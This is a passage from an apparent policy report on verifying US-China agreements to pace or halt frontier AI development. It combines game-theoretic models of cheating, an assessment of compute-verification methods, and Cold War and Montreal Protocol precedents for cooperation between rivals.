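- P(W|D) is the chance that the country that cheats first wins the race, provided there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. A country therefore does better by keeping the agreement if

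1 > (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) × U(W).

Suppose U(W) is 2 and P(doom) is 0.2. Cheating is then worth 1.6 × P(W|D), and keeping the agreement is worth 1, so a country gains by cheating only if its chance of winning after it cheats, P(W|D), is above 0.625. If the rival would notice at once, two equally matched countries would start the race level. Cheating would then give a country a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.8, so it would do better to keep the agreement.

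The longer a cheater goes undetected, the better its chance of winning. Suppose, for illustration, that each undetected month adds two percentage points to that chance. If inspectors find the breach after three months, the chance is 56% and cheating is worth about 0.9. If they need a year, the chance is 74% and cheating is worth about 1.18, so the agreement fails. The break-even delay is just over six months. If AI were advancing faster and each month added five points, the break-even delay would fall to two and a half months. Inspections that are fast enough today could therefore become too slow if AI progress speeds up.

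Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points to "break out time", roughly how long a state would need to build a bomb. This time affects how often inspectors have to check.

In Aarne and Petrie's own example, U(W) is at most 1.5 and P(doom) at least 0.1, and the agreement holds as long as the first cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. If the danger is great enough, cheating doesn't pay even for a country that is sure to win. This happens once P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third when U(W) is 1.5 and one half when it is 2. (The report prints this threshold as 1/U(W), an algebra slip that gives the right answer only when U(W) is 2.)

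Aarne and Petrie admit that valuing defeat the same as catastrophe is unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing is instead worth 0.5 in the first example, the break-even chance of winning falls from 62.5% to 50%, and cheating is as good as compliance even when the rival notices immediately. Fear of defeat drives countries to race in many of the earlier models, but here it helps sustain an agreement, because a country that breaks it might lose the race that follows.

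Fast detection also isn't enough to keep a country in the agreement if it is already far ahead. In the same example, if the United States had a 70% chance of winning an open race, leaving the agreement would be worth 1.12 to it, however good the inspections were. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the country behind could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the country ahead.

If an agreement only detects cheating, both countries keep large stocks of unrestricted chips, so its collapse could set off the same sudden race that Forethought fears for Plan A. Chips that block forbidden work themselves avoid this problem, but a country that found a way around the controls would gain a larger advantage because its rival's chips would still be locked.

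### What inspectors learn besides cheating

Governments almost never give each other's inspectors unrestricted access. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that inspections good enough to catch cheating may also expose secrets that would help the inspecting side in a war or an arms race.

In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other monitors it. Leaving aside discounting within a single period, the monitored state can be trusted to comply only if

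[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within the period, and τ is the chance that monitoring reveals an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. G is what a cheating state gains from success compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. S is the surplus the deal creates, which is also the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance that a cheating state loses it because monitoring or the finished weapon reveals the attempt.

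With invented values of 6 for S, 20 for G and 0.5 for k, monitoring must catch about 48% of attempts if λ is 0.2 and about 88% if λ is 0.3. A technology that a cheat can develop quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because beyond a certain degree of openness the inspecting state would gain more by using what it had learned against the other state than by keeping the deal. If that limit came at a 40% detection rate in the example, no deal would be possible, because compliance requires at least 48%. Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed only cheating, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

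Their clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors who searched his palaces could learn how to get past his guards. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the Central Intelligence Agency had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive visits, which American officials took as a sign of guilt, and the dispute contributed to the 2003 war.

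The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. So the problem arose in some very large arms races, though this doesn't mean that fear of inspection caused all of that spending.

AI inspections would carry similar risks. A list of a country's data centres could help a rival choose targets for the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. Inspectors might also learn how a company trains its models, or what an intelligence agency uses them for. Coe and Vaynman expect a given inspection to harm a closed state more than one with a free press, which suggests that Beijing would be more reluctant than Washington. But American companies have more advanced models, so Washington has more to fear from theft.

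Better inspection methods can reduce these risks. In the 1980s, American negotiators devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type, without revealing details of the permitted ones. Most proposals for checking AI data centres aim for something similar.

### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates 24 military technologies on two scales to find where this conflict between detection and secrecy is worst. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, since inspecting a widely used technology exposes more unrelated secrets.

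| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since about 1970 | Deals that rely on spying or restricted inspections, as with warships and aircraft |
| **Military use is hard to tell apart** | Deals that need intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" for agreements, as with cyber weapons and drones |

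Of the five technologies in the dead zone, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because any sign of an AI system's military purpose would be hidden in its code and because AI is spreading through both armies and economies. They conclude that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

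Their forecast is strongest for limits on military AI. An agreement on pacing or a halt would limit the most advanced systems whatever their purpose, so inspectors would need to tell a forbidden training run from permitted computing, such as answering customers' questions, rather than a military model from a civilian one. This is still difficult, but frontier training has a large physical footprint. Under such an agreement, AI would be somewhat closer to nuclear technology on the first scale, but its place on the second would not change, because the same data centres may serve banks, hospitals and armies.

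Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to regulate how states use AI than which AI they build. They acknowledge that a victim could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a rule against certain cyberattacks, but responding afterward would be of little use against an irreversible loss of control.

### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into two main jobs. Inspectors must confirm that the computing a country declares follows the rules, and that the country has no undeclared large-scale computing. The second job includes looking for secret sites and for secret activity inside known data centres.

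Large data centres are the easiest to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. These sites differ from other buildings mainly in their cooling equipment. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI has located sites that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so governments with spies and better satellites could presumably find many more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner.

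A determined government could hide its chips by spreading them out. Hiding 1% of the world's total in sites of just under 10,000 chips each would take only about 20 sites. Harack and colleagues cautiously assume that a developer could train a large model across many such sites with little loss of efficiency. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether surveillance could use heat, sound or sight to find data centers hidden underwater.

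Koopmanschap and Barten think it is technically feasible today for inspectors to track new chips from the factory, because so few companies make the essential parts. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. But China increasingly makes its own AI chips, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten do not assess whether Beijing would allow this.

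Checking what known chips are doing is harder. Harack and colleagues outline a method that wouldn't require a country to show its code to a rival:

1. Equipment in the data centre makes a short digital fingerprint of the programs and data in use. The owner cannot change the data later without the fingerprint ceasing to match.
2. The owner sends the original data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
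3. A program there confirms that the data match the fingerprint and tests whether the computing followed the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the neutral data centre.

Both countries would also have to inspect and monitor the hardware to make sure nobody bypassed the equipment that makes the fingerprints. Some AI chips already have security features that could make these fingerprints. Devices on the network between the chips could also make them, and Harack and colleagues think developers might design, build and deploy these devices in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take years. They would also be hard to trust, because nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

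The following table combines the assessments by Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues and Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Method | What it could check | Readiness | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large data centres | In use | Whatever the rival can find without permission |
| Chip tracking | Number and location of new chips | Technically feasible, needs cooperation | Each country's total computing power |
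| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden projects and false declarations | Close to ready, but effectiveness is unclear | Anything the person knows |
| Inspectors on site | Whether chips are present or switched off | Fairly quick to set up | Site layout, security and staff |
| Network devices and power sensors | Whether computing matches what the owner declared | Needs development and testing | Code and data, if the analysis is not confidential |
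| Features inside chips | What each chip has run | Some exist, new ones would take years | Code and data, if someone breaks the security |
| Neutral data centre | Whether code and models follow the rules | Not yet built | Only the result, if the security holds |

Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified in 2025, but could be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues agree that states could eventually become confident in such checks, but warn that a cheat could probably get around the chip-based methods and the separate devices until researchers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic about an early agreement. It says verification is likely feasible even if governments need it very soon, but that the vast majority of the methods it covers need years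 of research first.

These assessments are compatible if the first agreement relies on people and crude methods. Inspectors could monitor switched-off chips long before anyone could check a training run confidentially. However, switching chips off is better suited to halting AI development than to pacing it. Five years is also far longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents.

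Combining methods makes detection more likely, which is why Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ones. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of exposing a secret project within a year, together they would have a 78% chance. The real figure would probably be lower, because a government good at keeping secrets might defeat several methods at once.

### What would stay hidden

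Much of the research that makes AI more capable needs very little hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

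Small secret experiments are less damaging than they sound, because many ideas that work in them fail in large models. A secret team would need more chips to learn which ideas work in large models, and that would make the team easier to find. But even ideas tested only in small experiments could give a country a head start if the agreement collapsed.

Better algorithms also weaken the controls on hardware. If they halved the number of chips needed for a dangerous system every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would in just over three years need fewer than 10,000, the smallest number that satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before chip tracking or the monitoring of known sites does. A long agreement would also need limits on research, which are harder to check than limits on chips.

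Another gap is that inspections do little to stop misuse of a model that already exists, though they can make secret training risky. Aarne and Petrie note that a cheat might need to tamper with only one device to smuggle a powerful model out of a monitored data centre, while training a new one in secret would take a large number of altered chips. They suggest testing one finished chip in every thousand for tampering. If a cheat slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, this would catch at least one of them 63% of the time. With only 10 altered chips, the chance would be about 1%.

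People might report cheating that technical monitoring misses. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers can advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Rewards can encourage them to come forward, as in an American programme that has paid over $2 billion since 2010 for reports of financial crimes. Scher also guesses that outlawing the research would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. Such a law would do less to stop a secret project run by the government itself.

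Whistleblower programmes are among the detection methods closest to being ready, but their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved in a secret project and how loyal they are. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know about such a project, so these programmes may become less effective just as a country that cheats becomes able to make faster progress.

### Agreements that need little checking

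A warning line between the two governments needs almost no verification, because neither gives anything up by having one. Each must still decide whether to believe a particular message, but a false message wouldn't leave it keeping to limits that the other was breaking.

Exchanges of safety knowledge need only a little more verification. Scientists who receive a test method can try it themselves. But the sender can't be sure how the other country will use what it learns, so Harack and colleagues consider such exchanges workable today only if the sender finds the risk of misuse tolerable.

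Rules on the use of AI vary much more. No government is likely to let a rival inspect the software in its nuclear command system, so a rule requiring a human to make any decision to fire would be very hard to verify. Such a rule could still be worth having if each government would follow it anyway for its own safety. The great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without verification partly because they thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security.

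Pacing and a halt both need serious verification, but for different reasons. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less when the other side has 100. Similarly, a small secret project would gain a country less under pacing than under a halt, because its rival would still be advancing. But pacing keeps chips and researchers working on nearly the same things the agreement limits, so inspectors would find it harder to recognise a breach. Under a halt, they could at least treat any large training run as suspicious.

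The two governments could start developing ways to verify these agreements before deciding whether to sign one. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Baker and colleagues want pilot programmes, and want expert teams to try to defeat the proposed devices. American and Chinese engineers could do much of this on a small test cluster, without either country opening its real data centres or slowing its AI development.

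## Cases in which rival powers agreed on shared risks

Hostile governments have made agreements about shared dangers before, in several cases without allowing inspectors onto each other's soil. Most of the examples come from the Cold War, and people who think Washington and Beijing could reach a deal on AI often cite them. They cover most of the kinds of cooperation set out at the start of this report: a warning line, rules on use, an exchange of safety knowledge, and limits on weapons or chemicals. Of these, limits are the closest to agreed pacing or a halt.

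Five questions help to judge how closely each case resembles AI:

1. Did both sides fear the same thing?
2. Were they near parity, meaning roughly equal in whatever the agreement covered?
3. Could each check the other with its own means, without inspectors on the other's territory?
4. What did restraint cost?
5. Did officials or experts from the two sides already have working contacts?

### The hotline

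In October 1962 the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link between their capitals.

The idea of a hotline predated the Cuban missile crisis. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and both countries included better communications in their 1962 disarmament plans. But the Soviet Union would not agree to better communications separately from the rest of its plan. In December 1962, after the crisis, the United States suggested adopting such measures one at a time, and the two countries soon agreed on the hotline.

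The hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union cost very little. The two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) provided for a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each side gave four sets of teleprinters to the other, and they shared the cost of leasing the line. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the link to prevent the Soviet Union from misunderstanding American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. The agreement did not limit any weapon or military operation, so it required neither verification nor parity.

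### The test ban and the underground exception

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal as long as they did not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

The United States and the Soviet Union both had reason to fear fallout from nuclear tests. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water* recounts that an American bomb tested at Bikini atoll in March 1954 was almost twice as powerful as expected. The crew of a Japanese fishing boat and people on a nearby atoll got radiation sickness from its fallout. In another accident, rain carrying debris from a Soviet hydrogen bomb fell on Japan.

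The two sides still took eight years to reach a treaty, mainly because they could not agree on verification. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued that a test ban needed no inspections because other countries would detect any nuclear explosion. President Eisenhower replied that this was true only of the largest ones. Experts from both sides met in 1958 and designed a network of up to 180 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships. American underground tests then showed that the experts' methods were worse than expected at telling explosions from earthquakes. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of smaller tremors to identify the cause.

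They then haggled over how many visits a year the Soviet Union would allow. In 1960 the United States suggested 20 and the Soviet Union proposed three, according to a chronology in Time. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in spies. Khrushchev offered two or three again in December 1962, and by February 1963 the United States had lowered its request to seven.

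The value of a few extra visits depended on how well seismologists could rule out earthquakes. Suppose one secret test was hidden among 100 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose which sites to visit at random. Three visits would find it 3% of the time, and seven visits 7%. If better instruments cut the suspicious tremors to ten, the chances would be 30% and 70%. Better seismology would therefore have improved the chance of detection far more than a compromise at five visits.

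In July 1963 Khrushchev proposed a nuclear test ban that left out underground tests. According to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (2003), he told American and British negotiators on 15 July that he would not accept even a single inspection, and that he did not trust American assurances about spying. The negotiators finished the treaty in ten days, because each side could already detect tests in the air, in space and under water from outside the other's territory.

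The exception for underground tests also meant that the treaty required few concessions. Kennedy won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, by promising them an aggressive underground testing programme and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. As Kimball and Boese point out, the treaty did not slow weapons development, and underground testing continued for three decades. Ending the most visible tests also reduced public pressure for a complete ban.

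It is hard to say how much the Cuban crisis contributed. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests without inspections in September 1961, and Moscow rejected it. By July 1963 Moscow was willing to accept a very similar ban. The crisis had happened in between, but the Soviet Union had also carried out a large series of tests, so it had less to lose from a ban than in 1961, when it had only just resumed testing.

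China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Beijing called it a fraud, exploded its first nuclear weapon in October 1964 and kept testing above ground until 1980. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1963, but both had hydrogen bombs and enough experience to continue testing underground. China had not yet tested a bomb, so the ban would have held back its weapons program much more. China has a similar suspicion today that limits on AI would preserve America's lead.

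### Incidents at sea

The Soviet navy expanded in the 1960s and began following American warships around the world. Crews aimed weapons at each other, shone searchlights onto each other's bridges and sailed dangerously close. In May 1967 two Soviet destroyers collided with the same American ship on consecutive days, and the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, Gerald Ford, suggested letting the navy fire when challenged this way. The Johnson administration instead proposed talks in 1968. Moscow accepted in November 1970, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972.

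The Incidents at Sea (INCSEA) agreement required ships to keep clear of each other's formations and use agreed signals, and it barred each side from simulating attacks on the other. Naval attachés would handle complaints, and delegations would meet every year for a review. The two navies were still holding these reviews in 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

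The American admiral Elmo Zumwalt called the encounters a "running game of chicken", and the game of Chicken helps to explain why the rules worked. Under the earlier payoffs, a captain gets 5 for holding course while the other ship gives way, 0 for giving way alone, 3 if both give way and −5 for a collision. Without a rule, captains may act unpredictably. In equilibrium, each holds course 29% of the time, they collide in about 8% of encounters, and each expects about 2.1. If a rule decides which ship must give way, and each ship has priority half the time, each captain expects 2.5 and there are no collisions. A captain who has to give way has no reason to break the rule, because giving way yields 0 and a collision yields −5.

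The Soviet Union wanted to set minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The United States refused, partly because such limits would have made it harder to gather intelligence on Soviet ships. The historian Richard Moss writes for the U.S. Naval Institute that Moscow accepted general rules instead, on the understanding that the two sides could revisit distances later.

Moscow also had its own reasons to want an agreement. According to a paper by the historian David Winkler in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), a Soviet captain told an American delegate during the talks that the navy had put officers in their early thirties in command of its new missile ships and worried that some lacked the maturity or skill for the job. Winkler also thinks the Soviet navy, long the weakest service politically, enjoyed the prestige of dealing directly with its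 much stronger American counterpart.

The evidence that the agreement reduced incidents is good but imprecise. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, writes that incidents "dropped off substantially" in the first decade. According to FAS, US navy secretary John Lehman described them in 1985 as "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Neither gives yearly figures. McKinney (2019) criticises Winkler's book on the subject, *Incidents at Sea*, for using almost no Russian sources, so it is unclear whether Soviet officers thought the Americans kept to the rules equally well.

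The agreement also survived very bad periods in US-Soviet relations. The United States complained of eight incidents in the Barents Sea in April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the US navy considered postponing the annual review, but a Pentagon legal adviser objected that it was the right place to raise the complaints, and the Americans went to Moscow in May. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped.

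The U.S.–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet. At American insistence, it did not cover encounters between submarines, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry. It applied only on the high seas, so the rules were unclear when Soviet ships rammed two American warships off Crimea in 1988. The United States and China later copied much of it in their own maritime agreement but, as the U.S. Naval Institute notes, left out the special signals that helped captains understand each other's intentions.

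### SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two nuclear arms agreements at a summit in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The agreements limited weapons that both sides considered central to their security, which makes them the closest Cold War parallel to an agreement on the pace of AI development.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. Each country could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, a limit they later reduced to one site each. The treaty had no expiry date, but either side could leave on six months' notice, as the United States did in 2002. The second agreement, known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. It limited land-based launchers to 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for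 the Soviet Union, and set separate ceilings for launchers on submarines.

Limits on missile defence reduced the need for more missiles. If a country wants 200 warheads to get through and the enemy's defences can stop half of those launched, it has to launch 400. Better defences on one side would therefore have led to more missiles on the other. Soviet leaders disagreed at first. When President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged limits on missile defence at a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defences save lives and that the offensive missiles were the problem.

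Three things had changed by 1972. The Soviet Union had caught up in the number of land-based missiles, so a freeze would no longer leave it far behind. The American defence programme had become easier to give up because it was in political trouble at home, having survived a 1969 Senate vote only because of a tie. And both sides had satellites that could count missile silos. The agreements let each country check the other with its own "national technical means", which chiefly meant these satellites. They barred both sides from interfering with them or deliberately hiding weapons to prevent verification. The two governments also set up a joint commission to handle compliance questions.

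The largest gap in SALT I was that it did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles that could each carry three warheads to separate targets, and the Soviet Union followed later in the decade. A thousand such missiles counted as a thousand launchers but could carry 3,000 warheads. SALT I did not limit bombers either. Both sides kept adding warheads while staying within their launcher limits.

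The arms control agreement did not limit the number of warheads per missile, partly because satellites could not count them. The United States was also ahead in multiple-warhead technology and did not want to give it up. Some historians think American officials used arms control partly to move the competition into areas where they expected to win. An AI agreement that counted chips or data centres could have a similar weakness, because better algorithms would let each country do more with the hardware it was allowed.

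### Helping a rival control its weapons

A government can also make itself safer by helping its rival avoid accidents. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, which lock a weapon until someone enters the right code. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to use the locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could also kill Americans.

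This required no treaty or verification. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to want to control its weapons, and the United States gave up very little by explaining the principle of a lock. But the locks did not limit how many weapons either side built or how it planned to use them.

The United States was less willing to help China and Pakistan. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about the design of American weapons. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration considered sharing the technology with Pakistan but decided against it. Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden switch that could disable Pakistan's weapons.

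Political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares these cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and argues that the technology helps explain why the results differed. An outsider can explain the idea of a simple lock without revealing anything about a warhead. More advanced locks are built deep into the weapon, so useful help requires much closer contact between experts and is more likely to expose secrets. Such help is therefore more likely if scientists from the two countries already know and trust each other.

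RAND's January 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* attributes successful US cooperation with the Soviet Union partly to earlier engagement between experts. It says a lack of engagement hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour sharing. It therefore recommends that American and Chinese AI experts start building relationships before their governments need them.

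The lack of contact is probably only part of the explanation in China's case. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the two countries began working together on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety soon after relations opened up in the early 1970s. Their experts therefore knew each other before China asked for help with locks, but they had worked together on civil subjects, which may not have created enough trust to discuss weapons. Even the civil contacts have since weakened. A joint centre for nuclear security opened near Beijing about ten years ago, but rivalry has derailed official work on the subject. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, helped to host an unofficial meeting of experts there in July.

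RAND's commentary also warns that helping a rival with safety can increase danger. American officials feared that better control over its nuclear weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them at a higher state of readiness. AI has the same problem. Human feedback can train a model to be safer or to follow Communist Party ideology, and a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also help train it to do so. The commentary therefore favors starting with less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. It suggests that the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's existing AI regulations require in some form.

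### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Community signed in September 1987, is probably the most successful of these agreements. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Richer countries agreed to cut their use of the main CFCs by half by the end of the 1990s, while developing countries had ten more years to comply.

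In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers had not yet proved that CFCs caused it when negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol in 1987, but they had suspected since 1974 that the chemicals could damage ozone. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and many governments had signed a general convention on protecting the ozone layer in 1985.

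The hardest bargaining over the Montreal Protocol was between the United States, which wanted deep cuts in CFCs, and the European Community, which preferred to limit production capacity. This makes the protocol a weaker example of cooperation between military rivals, though the United States, the Soviet Union and later China all joined it. The Soviet Union got permission to finish factories already in its economic plan.

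In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The country would still gain about $1.4 trillion if it made the same cuts alone, so restraint was its best choice whatever other countries did. In the earlier worked example, the same was true only when AI was so dangerous that a country would do better not to race even if its rival did.

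Other countries had less to gain, particularly poor ones with more urgent needs, and might have let the rest of the world make the cuts. In *Environment and Statecraft*, the economist Scott Barrett (2003) argues that trade measures solved this problem. Members had to stop importing CFCs, and later products containing them, from countries outside the Montreal Protocol. The threat was credible because these bans protected members' own industries and kept production from moving abroad.

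Suppose that joining the Montreal Protocol costs a country 10 units, and that it would lose 30 units if all its trading partners shut out the goods the protocol restricts. If members account for a fifth of its trade in these goods, staying out costs 6 units, so the country does not join. If they account for half, staying out costs 15, so it joins, which makes membership more attractive to the next country. The tipping point is one third, where staying out costs as much as joining. To address this problem, the negotiators delayed the protocol's start until at least eleven countries accounting for two thirds of world CFC consumption had ratified it.

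The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members, and in 1990 its richer members also created a fund to help developing countries pay for alternatives to ozone-depleting chemicals. They agreed to add money if China and India joined, and both did within two years. This combination of trade penalties and payments is harder to copy between two superpowers. Trade measures work best when many countries can shut out a few. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has fewer new penalties left to threaten, though it could offer to relax these controls as a reward.

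The Montreal Protocol's first version did not end the use of CFCs or limit the chemicals that replaced them, some of which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Later amendments did both. Verification relies mainly on each country's own reports, but scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell sharply after the authorities there acted. The ozone layer could withstand a delay in detection of about five years, but a secret AI project could gain a decisive lead in much less time.

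### What the agreements had in common

| Agreement | Shared fear | Near parity? | Could each side check by itself? | Cost of restraint | Earlier contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | War by accident | Not needed | Nothing to check | Almost none | Disarmament talks since the 1950s |
| Test ban | Fallout | In part, as both had hydrogen bombs | Yes | Low, because tests moved underground | Years of test-ban talks |
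| Incidents at Sea | A collision that leads to fighting | No, the US navy was stronger | Yes, crews saw any breach | Low | Few between the navies |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty | An expensive race in missiles and defences | Roughly, in launchers | Yes, by satellite | Moderate | Summit discussions in 1967 |
| Advice on weapon locks | Unauthorised use | No, the United States knew more | No, but there was little need | Very low | Expert contacts |
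| Montreal Protocol | Loss of the ozone layer | No | Partly, from trade and air samples | Low compared with the benefits | Convention of 1985 |

Rival powers could reach agreements even when relations were hostile. On 8 May 1972, just over two weeks before the Moscow agreements, Nixon announced that he was mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, but Brezhnev still received him in Moscow. Agreements were usually narrow and often followed a scare, such as the Cuban missile crisis, the 1967 collisions between American and Soviet warships, or the discovery of the ozone hole. They did not always follow quickly, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement came five years after the collisions.

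Parity mattered most when an agreement capped the two sides' forces. The Soviet navy accepted safety rules while it was weaker, but Moscow accepted a freeze on launchers only after it had caught up. China could therefore agree to a warning line while it is behind in AI and still refuse a limit on development.

The shared fear also has to be about what the agreement limits. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of AI risk they tracked except privacy. But strong overlap on a topic such as how much users know about an AI system would support shared standards much better than a slowdown. The documents also date from before President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, one of the main American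 texts in the comparison.

### The problem with choosing successes

This section includes only cases in which rivals reached an agreement, so it is a poor guide to how often they do. Suppose 50 serious scares between rivals led to five agreements. Someone who studied those five would find a scare behind each one, even though only 10% of scares led to an agreement. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that agreements to limit arms are much rarer than the arms races they might have stopped.

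The successes may also have been easy. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that states mostly keep their agreements because many agreements require little more than the states would have done anyway. The test ban fits this argument, since both superpowers kept testing underground. So does the American position on CFCs. SALT I required more, but each side could still pursue the improvements it valued most.

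Comparing failures and successes within the same case avoids part of this problem. The test-ban talks failed for years while they covered underground explosions, and succeeded within ten days once the negotiators dropped underground tests. The governments and the weapons were the same, so the difficulty of checking underground tests, and what the governments would have lost by giving them up, must explain much of the difference. Weapon locks allow a similar comparison, since the United States shared the idea with one rival and later refused to help another.

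Even these comparisons can't show whether a country would give up a technology it expected to be decisive. By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other regardless of how the talks ended, so a modest violation of SALT I would not have won the Cold War. A government that thinks a few months' lead in AI could permanently decide the contest would take a much greater risk by signing a similar agreement.

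## Cases in which agreement failed or was broken

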